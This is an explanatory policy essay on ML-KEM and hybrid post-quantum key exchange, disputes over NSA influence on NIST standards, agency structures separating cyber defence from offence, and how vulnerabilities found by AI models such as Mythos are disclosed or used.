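ML-KEM, which its designers called Kyber, relies on equations that contain small errors. Patton and Schwabe (Schwabe is one of the designers) begin with a version that has no errors. Alice publishes a grid of numbers *A* and a list *t = As*, where *s* is her secret list of numbers. As in Diffie-Hellman, all the arithmetic keeps only remainders, here after division by 3,329. Anyone can solve these equations for *s* by ordinary algebra, so Alice adds a small random error to each one and publishes *t = As + e* instead. The equations have hundreds of unknowns, and once the errors are added, nobody has published a practical way to recover *s*, even with a quantum computer.

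A small example modulo 97 shows why the errors don't stop Alice herself. The rows of *A* are (12, 45) and (67, 8), her secret is (1, −2), and her errors are (1, 0).

1. Alice publishes *A* and t = (20, 51).
2. Bob wants to send her a secret bit, which is 1. He picks small numbers of his own, here (1, 1), which means he adds the two rows of *A* together. He adds errors of 0 and −1 and sends (79, 52).
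3. He combines Alice's *t* in the same way, which gives 71, and adds an error of −1. Because his bit is 1, he also adds 48, about half of 97. The total is 118, so he sends the remainder, 21. For a 0 he would have left out the 48.
4. Alice uses her secret to calculate 21 − (79 × 1 + 52 × −2) = 46. This is close to 48 and far from 0, so she knows that Bob sent a 1.

Numbers this small protect nothing. Real ML-KEM sends 256 random bits in this way, and both sides derive their shared secret from them.

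Cryptographers call this lattice cryptography because the equations describe a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM uses a structured lattice, building *A* from blocks of 256 numbers with a repeating algebraic pattern. The smallest version, ML-KEM-512, works in 512 dimensions. An unstructured lattice of that size would need 262,144 independent numbers, but ML-KEM-512's needs only 1,024. The larger versions, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, use more blocks of the same size. The repeating pattern makes ML-KEM faster and its messages shorter, but it might also help an attacker.

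### One key from two secrets

Most browsers use ML-KEM as half of a hybrid. Akamai's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes X25519MLKEM768 as the de facto standard. It pairs ML-KEM-768 with X25519, a key exchange on Bernstein's own Curve25519. The two computers run both exchanges, and each exchange gives them a 32-byte secret. They then put both secrets, together with a record of the handshake, through a key derivation function (KDF), which scrambles its inputs much as a hash does:

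session key = KDF(ML-KEM secret, X25519 secret, handshake)

An attacker who breaks ML-KEM completely learns the first secret, but the key still looks random to them because they cannot guess the other input. If a quantum computer breaks X25519 instead, the ML-KEM secret protects the key in the same way. The two secrets must be mixed thoroughly. If a designer took half the key from each secret, an attacker who broke one method would learn half the key. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, uses another sound arrangement for company networks. An ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange runs first, its key encrypts the ML-KEM exchange, and the outputs of both go into the final keys.

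Keeping the older method, X25519, as insurance alongside ML-KEM-768 makes the exchange less than 3 per cent longer. Patton and Schwabe put the messages for X25519 at 64 bytes and those for ML-KEM-768 at 2,272. The older method would not help if a bug in the ML-KEM code let an intruder take over the whole computer, since that would expose both secrets.

### Bernstein's objections

Bernstein had a stake in NIST's contest, because he belonged to teams that entered it. One of their designs, NTRU Prime, lost to Kyber, though NIST did select SPHINCS+, a signature scheme he had worked on. But he was right about Dual_EC, and others can check most of his arguments.

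In March 2022 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA, and he sued that August because NIST had not supplied them. According to an October 2023 report in *New Scientist*, the documents he obtained showed that a group calling itself NIST's post-quantum cryptography team included many NSA members, and that NIST had met someone from GCHQ. Contact alone proves little, because the law requires NIST to consult the NSA. But NIST had promised more openness after Dual_EC, and it should have disclosed who was on the team without a lawsuit.

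The same month, Bernstein accused NIST of a basic mistake in estimating how hard Kyber-512 is to break. NIST wanted its lowest security category to be at least as strong as AES with a 128-bit key, and it estimated that trying every such key would take about 2¹⁴³ simple operations. The best known attacks on Kyber repeat a calculation a vast number of times and keep fetching data from a huge memory, which also takes a lot of effort. Bernstein said NIST had multiplied the effort of calculation by the effort of memory access when it should have added them. As a hypothetical example, if an attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and each step needed 2³⁰ operations of calculation and a memory access equivalent to 2⁴⁰ operations, adding would give a total of about 2¹⁴⁰ operations, which is below the AES estimate, while multiplying would give 2¹⁷⁰, which is far above it.

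- Adding gives 2¹⁰⁰ × (2³⁰ + 2⁴⁰), or about 2¹⁴⁰, which is an eighth of NIST's target.
- Multiplying gives 2¹⁰⁰ × 2³⁰ × 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁷⁰, which is about 130 million times the target.

Bernstein is right that the total work for two consecutive tasks is the sum of the work for each. It is harder to settle whether NIST broke that rule and how much work a memory access on that scale would take. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum project, told *New Scientist* that NIST disagreed with the analysis and that the question had no scientifically certain answer. Either way, an attack requiring about 2¹⁴⁰ operations is far out of reach. NIST also recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default, so an agency hoping to exploit a weak Kyber-512 would need its targets to choose the smallest version against NIST's advice.

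Bernstein has fought hardest at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, including TLS. A proposal there would define how to use ML-KEM alone in TLS, without the elliptic-curve half. In 2025 he argued that the NSA was in effect using its purchasing power to buy this standard. He quoted a Cisco engineer who had said the company would implement ML-KEM alone because that was what some customers were willing to buy.

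*Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, gives Bernstein's technical reasons. Some concern software. Kyber's reference code has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, in which an eavesdropper learns about the key from how long a calculation takes. Others concern the mathematics. A 2010 paper proposed lattices of 256 dimensions and estimated that breaking them would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many small improvements in attacks have since made such lattices far easier to break, and two more appeared in late 2025. In February 2026 another paper claimed to save a few bits of work in attacking ML-KEM itself by using its block structure. Bernstein compares the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid system to a seatbelt, which costs almost nothing and limits the damage when something else fails.

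None of these results comes close to breaking ML-KEM. The software argument seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on guesses about future mathematics. New cryptographic code has bugs, and X25519 has been in use for much longer.

### The case for trusting ML-KEM

ML-KEM's history is very different from Dual_EC's. Its designers are known academics and company researchers, most of them based in Europe, and they explained their choices. They entered a public contest in which competitors had a strong incentive to break one another's work, and did. Tech Monitor's *Vulnerabilities reported in post-quantum encryption algorithm* notes that two entries, Rainbow and SIKE, proved vulnerable to attacks with ordinary computers. Researchers in Leuven broke SIKE in 2022 in under an hour. These failures show that outside experts were looking for weaknesses, but also that a fatal one can turn up late,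 since SIKE had survived five years of the contest. NIST said in its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". This is less reassuring, because putting a trapdoor in Dual_EC required NIST's trust but not its cooperation.

ML-KEM also has no obvious place to hide a secret like the one in Dual_EC, where everyone shared a point Q that the NSA had chosen. In ML-KEM, the user's computer generates a new grid *A* for each key from a random seed, using a public hash function. A "nobody but us" weakness would have to be a mathematical attack that the NSA had discovered and everyone else had missed. That has happened before, when IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis more than a decade before academics published it.

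The NSA's own use of the algorithm counts against this suspicion. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the agency requires ML-KEM-1024 at all classification levels. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* says that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies will phase out older systems that can't. If the NSA knew of a practical attack, it would be risking the exposure of American military secrets if China found the attack too. Rob Joyce, then the agency's director of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg in 2022 that "there are no backdoors."

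This is good evidence but not proof. The agency might know of an attack that works only on the smaller versions, just as DES was breakable with its 56-bit key but would not have been with a longer one. Its programme for protecting secrets with commercial products, Commercial Solutions for Classified, also requires two independent layers of encryption. Both layers can use the same algorithms, so they guard mainly against faulty products, which are the subject of Bernstein's software argument, and not against an unexpected mathematical attack.

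The main practical argument against hybrids is that using two methods means more code to write, test and certify, and more combinations that both ends have to support. Once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, the older half will add no security, and organisations will have to change their systems a second time to remove it. The options can multiply quickly for digital signatures, where Akamai counts 18 identifiers for combined signatures in messages and another 15 proposed for TLS. The argument is much weaker for key exchange, because almost everyone has settled on one combination and already runs X25519.

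### What other governments advise

European agencies have looked at the same algorithms and reached different conclusions:

| Agency | Advice on hybrid key exchange |
|---|---|
| NSA (United States) | Trusts ML-KEM-1024 alone and does not require a hybrid for security, but accepts one where a protocol or compatibility calls for it |
| ANSSI (France) | Wants hybrids during the transition, and treats ML-KEM alone as an option only after about 2030 |
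| BSI (Germany) | Recommends using post-quantum key exchange only in combination with an established method |
| NCSC (Britain) | Accepts hybrids as an interim step, and advises organisations that choose one to plan a later move to post-quantum methods alone |

ANSSI and the BSI do no foreign signals intelligence, while the NCSC belongs to GCHQ. A critic would expect this pattern if an offensive mission made agencies less keen on hybrids, but it also fits an honest disagreement over whether untested mathematics or extra complexity is the greater danger. Four agencies are too few to tell which explanation is right. Pushing everyone towards the largest and slowest version of ML-KEM would also make little sense if the NSA wanted to discourage strong encryption.

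Different national rules also cost companies money. *Comments on EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025), an industry submission, says that close alignment between the EU's recommendations and those already published is essential for European companies with global markets.

In practice the NSA has moved closer to the others. Its advisory of 2 December 2026 told organisations to upgrade their servers to TLS 1.3 and, according to iTnews, pointed them to the hybrid methods that the IETF has published as RFC 10024. An agency trying to keep people away from hybrids would not have pointed organisations to them.

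### The dispute over TLS

Hybrids have become the normal way to protect web traffic against quantum computers. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that post-quantum encryption protects 52 per cent of the connections Firefox starts, and that the browser will keep preferring the hybrid X25519MLKEM768 wherever a server supports it. Cloudflare put the share at 73 per cent for human traffic to its own network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

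The proposal to use ML-KEM alone was still contested in mid-2026. It had already failed once to win enough support in the IETF's working group, and on 30 June Bernstein wrote that a second round had a week left. The IETF says it looks for rough consensus rather than voting, but Bernstein says the process is effectively a vote. He also complains that the proposal's supporters answered the minor objections and ignored the fundamental ones.

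The document would only describe an option, so approving it would not require any website to drop its hybrid. Bernstein answers that corporate buyers would take approval as an endorsement. He has a point, since NIST's experience with Dual_EC shows that an optional algorithm can become the default in a product sold to governments. But Dual_EC had a trapdoor, whereas if ML-KEM is sound, a buyer who chooses it alone loses only a safety margin.

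### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from unreleased versions of its Claude models. Two weeks earlier it had shared them with several cryptographers, who joined with others to form the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) counts 21 members. The group is independent of Anthropic, but not all its members are neutral about lattices. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design Kyber.

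The main result is a new quantum algorithm for some of the problems that underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as roughly n^(O(log n)) when the number of blocks stays fixed, where *n* is the size of each block. Cryptographers had expected the cost of an attack to rise exponentially as the blocks grew. This cost rises far more slowly, but from an enormous starting point. Two invented formulas with the right general shape show how a method can be a breakthrough and still be useless in practice:

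| Block size *n* | Older attack, if it cost 2^(n/2) | Newer attack, if it cost n^(16 log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

In this illustration, the newer attack needs less computation than the older ones only when the blocks are dozens of times larger than today's. ML-KEM keeps its block size at 256 and gains strength by adding more blocks. The review group called the amount of computation the attack really needs "galactic". Even against ML-KEM-512, the weakest version, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. The older attacks on ML-KEM need less computation but are still far beyond anyone's reach.

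Anthropic agreed that the result has no practical consequences for today's security systems. But it said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which use fully random grids and much longer messages. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

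The review group expects others to improve the new attack soon, but says it is unclear whether any improvement will make the real standards easier to break. There is some reason for caution about how long to rely on human review. In July, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model took 60 hours to improve the best attack on HAWK, another candidate for a NIST signature standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK's design for two years before Mythos's attack effectively halved its key strength.

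The group's advice was to continue the move to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level that each application can support, and build systems so that engineers can replace one algorithm quickly. It encouraged hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations, and urged NIST to standardise more varied designs even if they are less efficient. Stopping would be worse than continuing. Daniele Micciancio, a member of the group, noted in remarks reported by The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that companies would be left with methods such as RSA, which need far fewer quantum resources to break. The NCSC also told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. (A separate discovery, which the American and British governments have not described, affects algorithms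 already in use, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported.)

### Why a surprise is not evidence of sabotage

Anthropic's result surprised lattice specialists. An independent researcher who had reviewed it told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise." To accuse the NSA of sabotage, a critic would have to show that the agency knew of the weakness when NIST chose Kyber and steered the choice because of it. Nothing in the papers suggests either. Kyber's designers had published an ordinary reason for using the structure, that it makes encryption fast and compact. A saboteur would also have gained nothing from an attack that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

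The result does not clear the NSA either. Honest and dishonest designers were about equally likely to end up with mathematics that later turned out weaker than expected, so the result should hardly change anyone's opinion of the agency.

The case for hybrids is the same whether ML-KEM fails because of sabotage by a spy, a programmer's mistake or a mathematical discovery. As an invented example, suppose ML-KEM has a 5 per cent chance of failing against ordinary computers during the years that a message must stay secret, and X25519 has a 2 per cent chance. If the two failures are independent, a hybrid of the two has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. Anthropic's papers are a reason to raise the estimate for ML-KEM a little, which makes adding X25519 more valuable.

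Today's usual hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with X25519, protects against software faults in ML-KEM and against mathematical attacks with ordinary computers. It would not protect against the new attack, because a quantum computer large enough to run that attack would also break X25519 easily. To guard against quantum attacks on ML-KEM, engineers would have to combine it with a second post-quantum method built on different mathematics. In 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup for this reason. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, and NIST planned to finish the standard in 2027.

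## Does it help to separate defence from offence?

The four agencies that disagree about hybrids represent three ways to organise a government's defensive work. The NSA handles both defence and offence. Britain's NCSC has its own name and chief executive but belongs to GCHQ. France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI are civilian agencies that only defend, while other parts of their governments do the spying. If the conflict comes from having both missions in one agency, the French and German design should remove it.

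### Who the defenders answer to

The United States also has a civilian defender, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works alongside the NSA.

| Agency | Who chooses its head | Who pays | What happens to a flaw it finds | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, through the defence and intelligence budgets | The VEP board decides, and offensive agencies have votes | Unclassified advice, though a 1959 law lets it withhold almost anything about its own activities |
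| NCSC | GCHQ, whose director the foreign secretary appoints | Parliament, mainly through the intelligence agencies' shared budget | GCHQ's equities process decides, usually with someone from the NCSC in the chair | Unclassified advice, but freedom of information law does not apply to it |
| ANSSI | The government, and the head works under the prime minister | Parliament, through the prime minister's budget | No public rule makes it tell the intelligence services | Advice and warnings, including about a flaw whose maker fails to tell users |
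| BSI | The government, through the Interior Ministry | Parliament, through the Interior Ministry's budget | The law lets it pass findings to other authorities that need them | Public warnings about flaws and products, normally after telling the maker |
| CISA | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, through the homeland security budget | The VEP board decides, unless CISA found it through research or incident response and means to disclose it quickly | Unclassified advice and warnings |

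In the American and British intelligence agencies, the head of defence reports to someone who is also responsible for spying. The NSA's current director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The Senate confirmed him for both posts by 71 votes to 29, according to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader*.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, comes closest to a clean separation because it has no offensive mission of its own. Since 2023 French law has required software makers to report serious flaws to it, much as China requires reports to its industry ministry. But ANSSI works with the armed forces and the intelligence services when France is under attack, and outsiders can't check what they tell one another about flaws.

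Germany separates defence from offence less clearly. The BSI, its cybersecurity agency, grew out of the cryptographic office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, and became a civilian agency in 1991. But the Interior Ministry supervises both the BSI and the federal police, and since 2017 it has also run ZITiS, which develops surveillance tools. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published internal documents according to which the BSI had helped the police develop spyware. A new government promised in 2021 to make the BSI more independent and to stop keeping security flaws open, but it collapsed in 2024 without passing such a law.

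### The plan to split the NSA

After Snowden's leaks, President Obama asked five advisers, known as the President's Review Group, to review American surveillance. In December 2013 the group recommended taking the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, out of the agency. Staff who find a way into a system, the group wrote, "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". A successful break-in also brings senior managers new intelligence, while steady defensive work rarely produces anything as dramatic. And the experts the group consulted did not trust the NSA's commitment to defence.

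The new agency would have stayed in the Defense Department, under the defence secretary's cyber policy staff. The group thought the Department of Homeland Security would be a better place for it but expected Congress to resist moving the money. The compromise would have left the defence secretary in charge of both the spies and the defenders, but it had the great advantage that the experts would have moved along with the mission.

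The group also wanted the government to support encryption standards, and not to weaken them or commercial software. It said the NSA should not store ordinary encrypted traffic, such as VPN connections, to read later. Yet it reported that it knew of no weakness created by the US government in widely available software that let criminals or foreign governments decrypt users' data. By then an intruder had replaced the Dual_EC point in Juniper's firewalls, though the public learned of this only two years later. The group's statement may still be literally correct, since Juniper used its own point, but it was far too reassuring.

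Obama rejected the split before the review group could publish its findings, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016). He also kept one officer in charge of the NSA and Cyber Command, which the group had wanted to divide, and his January 2014 speech on surveillance left out the proposed promise on encryption. He followed the group's advice more closely on zero-days. The group had said that agencies should use them only rarely and briefly, after a review by several departments. The White House adopted a policy of disclosing most flaws, but let agencies keep some for years.

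### Merged in 2016, partly restored in 2019

Two years later the NSA did the opposite of what the group had advised. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged the operational parts of the offensive and defensive directorates into a Directorate of Operations. MeriTalk's *The Situation Report* reported that roughly 3,000 defensive staff would move there.

Rogers complained of "walls of granite" between the two sides, in a talk reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats* (2016). He told FCW (2016) that he loved the defensive staff's expertise but wanted them to work with the spies "at a much lower level". Kenneth Minihan, who became director in 1996, had already put defensive staff in the NSA's signals intelligence hub. Announcing the 2016 reorganisation, NSA (2016) cited more complex threats and the rapid evolution of global networks, and said that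 both core missions "remain unchanged".

Rogers had a point, because people who attack and defend the same kinds of system can learn a lot from each other. But the merger also left the NSA without a directorate devoted to defence. His successor, General Paul Nakasone, created a new one in October 2019, the Cybersecurity Directorate, which the NSA described as unifying its foreign intelligence and cyber defence missions. A spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *NSA to establish new Cybersecurity Directorate to boost defense* that the aim was to share more of what the agency learned from spying with other agencies and companies. In The Cipher Brief's *NSA’s New Directorate Expected to Strengthen Offensive Capabilities*, Kevin McLaughlin, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, welcomed the change because it put the agency's cybersecurity work under one senior leader who reported directly to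 the director.

The best public evidence of results is the NSA's report of a Windows certificate flaw, which Microsoft patched three and a half months after the directorate opened. It doesn't prove much about the new structure, because the NSA had also reported flaws to companies under the earlier ones. But the old structure was a poor safeguard. The NSA had a separate defensive directorate when it promoted Dual_EC and when it began using EternalBlue, so the separation that Rogers disliked had not made the defenders an effective check on offence.

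In September 2026 Rudd began reorganising the NSA again, into five mission centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the centres would replace the existing directorates and were meant to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026) was less certain that they would replace the directorates. It also reported that Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking unit, would get a large budget increase and belong to global intelligence. Defence would therefore have its own chief again, separate from the elite hackers but under the same director. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*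 reported that officials hoped to have the new structure fully working by January 2027, and that a former official said the 2016 restructuring was still unfinished.

### How much of CISA is left

Congress created CISA in 2018 to protect civilian federal networks and help the companies that run power, water and other essential services. In 2025 it lost about a third of its staff to dismissals, buyouts and resignations. In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, people who worked with the agency said that by February 2026 it had closed whole divisions, and that organisations that used to ask it for help were turning to consultants and industry groups.

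CISA has since begun to rebuild. At the time of a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026, it had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Six days later the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical jobs and expected over 400 more in the coming months, as MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported. Another 400 would leave CISA about 600 people short if the earlier figure already counts the 200, or about 400 short if it doesn't. Recruits also need security clearances, and about 250 were waiting for theirs in September, according to Smalley's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026).

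The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would instead cut CISA's funding and staff. MeriTalk puts the cut at $385 million and about 867 posts, while ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts it at around $700 million and 900 posts. Either cut would be hard to combine with a hiring drive.

The number of staff is also a crude guide to what the agency can do. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the people it dismissed included members of its red teams, who attack a network with permission to find its weak points. New recruits may take years to match them. Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office in August to investigate the effects of the cuts because they thought little was known about them, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig,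 2026). CISA has kept some of its ability to help. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at the November hearing that it had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed the states.

CISA is also politically weak. It has had no confirmed director since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. His nominee, Michael LoSapio, called CISA one of the country's few truly defensive cybersecurity agencies but would not promise to ask for more money. A senator who opposed him said he lacked independence from the White House, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee 'disqualified' after nomination hearing*.

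### What a separate defender can add

The NSA's case for integration is strongest on expertise. Even the Review Group accepted that people learn by both breaking into systems and blocking break-ins, and said collaboration between the two sides "could and must occur" after a split. An agency that spies on foreign hackers may also see an attack coming before the victim does, but it may be slower to warn an outside body than its own defenders, because a warning can reveal how it knew. Another advantage is the NSA's authority to set binding rules for military and intelligence systems. A civilian agency can have legal powers of its own, as CISA does over other civilian federal agencies, but neither CISA nor the NSA can simply order most companies to install a patch.

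Most of these benefits come from spies passing information to defenders, which doesn't obviously require the spies' boss to decide what the defenders may say. The NSA's 2019 directorate was supposed to help outsiders in this way, which suggests that the agency thought it could share more with them without basing them at its Fort Meade headquarters.

A separate agency has the advantage when it needs companies to confide in it. A company that reports a break-in may have to describe systems it has not yet repaired, and if it reports to the NCSC, it is telling part of GCHQ. British companies work with the NCSC anyway, and its campaign against fake websites produced good results, so a connection to spies does not make trust impossible. But a foreign company, or one that sells encryption, has more reason to hesitate.

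In the earlier model, an agency with both missions may count too little of the public's loss, *L*. Separating the missions gives the defensive agency the opposite bias. It gains nothing from the intelligence, *B*, so it will want to disclose a flaw whenever *L* is above zero. In the earlier example, where *B* was 20 and *L* was 100, disclosure would be the right choice. But if *B* were 200, the country would lose twice as much from disclosure as it gained. A separate defender is therefore well suited to argue for disclosure, but it should not decide alone. Somebody above both agencies has to weigh their arguments.

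### When the defender has to ask the spies

An advocate can argue only about flaws it knows of and understands. The Department of Homeland Security represents civilian defence on the VEP board and relies mainly on CISA for technical advice. CISA therefore needs people who can check what the NSA tells the board about a flaw.

NIST is legally separate from the NSA, but that did not keep the back door out of Dual_EC, because NIST relied on the NSA's expertise. The separation may even have helped the back door spread, because people who would have been suspicious of an NSA standard trusted one with NIST's name on it.

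ANSSI and the BSI have a better chance of avoiding this. ANSSI has several hundred staff and the BSI well over a thousand, and both employ their own cryptographers. They openly disagreed with the NSA about using ML-KEM alone. Whether or not they are right, they could assess the mathematics themselves and reach their own conclusion.

A civilian agency can learn how attacks work without spying on anyone. Its red teams can break into systems with the owners' consent, its researchers can search widely used products for flaws, and it can report everything they find. CISA lost some of its independence from the NSA when it dismissed red-team members, because it now has fewer people who can question what the NSA tells it.

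Defence can also lose its independence at the level of the White House. The National Cyber Director is the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity and works outside the intelligence services. Jay Clayton began filling in as director in November 2026, after Trump removed the previous one, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, one of the two officials the head of the NSA answers to. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent replacement. Until the Senate confirms her, a dispute between CISA and the NSA could reach a White House whose senior cybersecurity adviser also oversees the intelligence agencies.

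## What happens when AI companies find the flaws first?

Intelligence agencies used to get new zero-days by hiring people who could find them or by buying them from contractors such as Trenchant. AI companies can now find large numbers of flaws with their own models. A company that finds a flaw this way is the first to choose whether to disclose it or keep it secret. An agency may learn of the flaw only if the company reports it or the agency finds it using the company's model.

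### From Mythos to the PHP flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Human reviewers had checked only a small share of them, and nearly all were still unpatched.

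When a model reports a flaw, someone still has to reproduce it to confirm that it exists, and users are protected only after the maker issues a patch and they install it. Suppose a model reports 10,000 flaws, reviewers confirm 1,600 and makers patch 400. The headline figure would be 10,000, but users would be protected from at most 400 of those flaws. The 1,200 confirmed but unpatched flaws would be the most useful to a spy.

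In October 2026 companies and government agencies rushed to patch two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Someone had found the flaws with an OpenAI model. Michael Daniel told the news agency AFP that they were a prime example of a real AI finding, but that many others were "not real" or were in software that nobody connects to the internet (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026).

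Daniel, the former White House adviser who now wants to move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), said attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 per cent of flaws, and he saw no sign of that share rising. But the number of disclosed flaws is rising. If his rate holds, attackers would eventually use about 250 to 300 of the flaws that Google counted as newly disclosed in January 2026, and 540 to 640 of those disclosed in August.

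Attackers are also faster. According to Daniel, it used to take a month or two for someone to publish a working demonstration of an attack, and another month or two for criminals to add it to their kits. Each step now takes hours or days. Large companies used to test a patch thoroughly before installing it, but he thinks they no longer have time. Suppose installing a patch at once carries a 1 per cent chance of an outage costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. If a week of testing adds even a 0.1 per cent chance of a $50 million attack, the expected loss from waiting is $50,000. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Britain's NCSC tells organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that will clear "decades of technical debt".

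Daniel recalled that Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacker who published the VEP charter, has compared AI companies' discovery of flaws to a cleansing forest fire in old software. The agencies would also lose their stocks of retained flaws. An agency that expects to lose a flaw soon has less reason to keep it for years, but more reason to use it quickly.

### A flaw's route through Gold Eagle

The White House created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 to deal with flaws that AI finds. According to Mondaq, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together. Suppose an AI company's model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use:

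1. The company decides whether to report it. Taking part is voluntary.
2. Gold Eagle receives the report, checks that the flaw is real, and combines it with any duplicates.
3. It ranks the flaw against others, because there are too many to fix at once.
4. It tells the program's maker through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA already uses VINCE for ordinary reports.
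5. The maker writes a patch. Gold Eagle helps to get it, and the information people need to act on it, to federal agencies and the operators of essential services.

The company that found the flaw, the people who check it, the coordinators at VINCE and the maker therefore all know about it before there is a patch. Some operators may also know, if they need to take precautions early. CISA's description, as Mondaq quotes it, assigns the checking to the clearinghouse as a whole, not to one of the three departments. This matters because one of them, the Department of War, includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which have offensive uses for a confirmed, unpatched flaw.

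Gold Eagle's stated aims are all defensive, but that doesn't amount to a ban on offensive use. The closest thing to a ban is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. The Act also lets the government use that information only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Gathering foreign intelligence is not on the list, but an agency could still argue that breaking into a foreign hacking group's servers protects American systems.

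The Act's scope is also uncertain. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and Mondaq advised companies to seek legal counsel if they were unsure that it covered what they sent to Gold Eagle. Where the Act falls short, a company could ask for a contract clause that keeps its reports away from the NSA's hackers. A published rule would be better, because it would also cover companies that didn't think to ask.

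Experts have doubted whether the clearinghouse will work at all. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that they considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, seemed to have similarly modest expectations when he called for "ruthless prioritization" in August. His agency had lost about a third of its staff the year before, and it cannot write other companies' patches.

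If Gold Eagle succeeds, it would become a more attractive target for thieves, because the more companies take part, the more confirmed, unpatched flaws it will hold in one place. The Clipper chip's database of escrowed keys would have been a similar target. The best protection is to send each flaw quickly to the maker of the affected product and record everyone who looks at it in the meantime.

### The NSA's own use of Mythos

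In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to a summary in Fat Tail Daily, an Australian investment newsletter, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use, and one person close to the operation told the newspaper that Mythos "would be useful" for breaking into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. The newsletter concludes that this was probably already happening, but the source said only that the model would be useful for it.

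Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of citizens or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Neither of those limits rules out hacking a foreign government, so the reported work would not necessarily have violated them.

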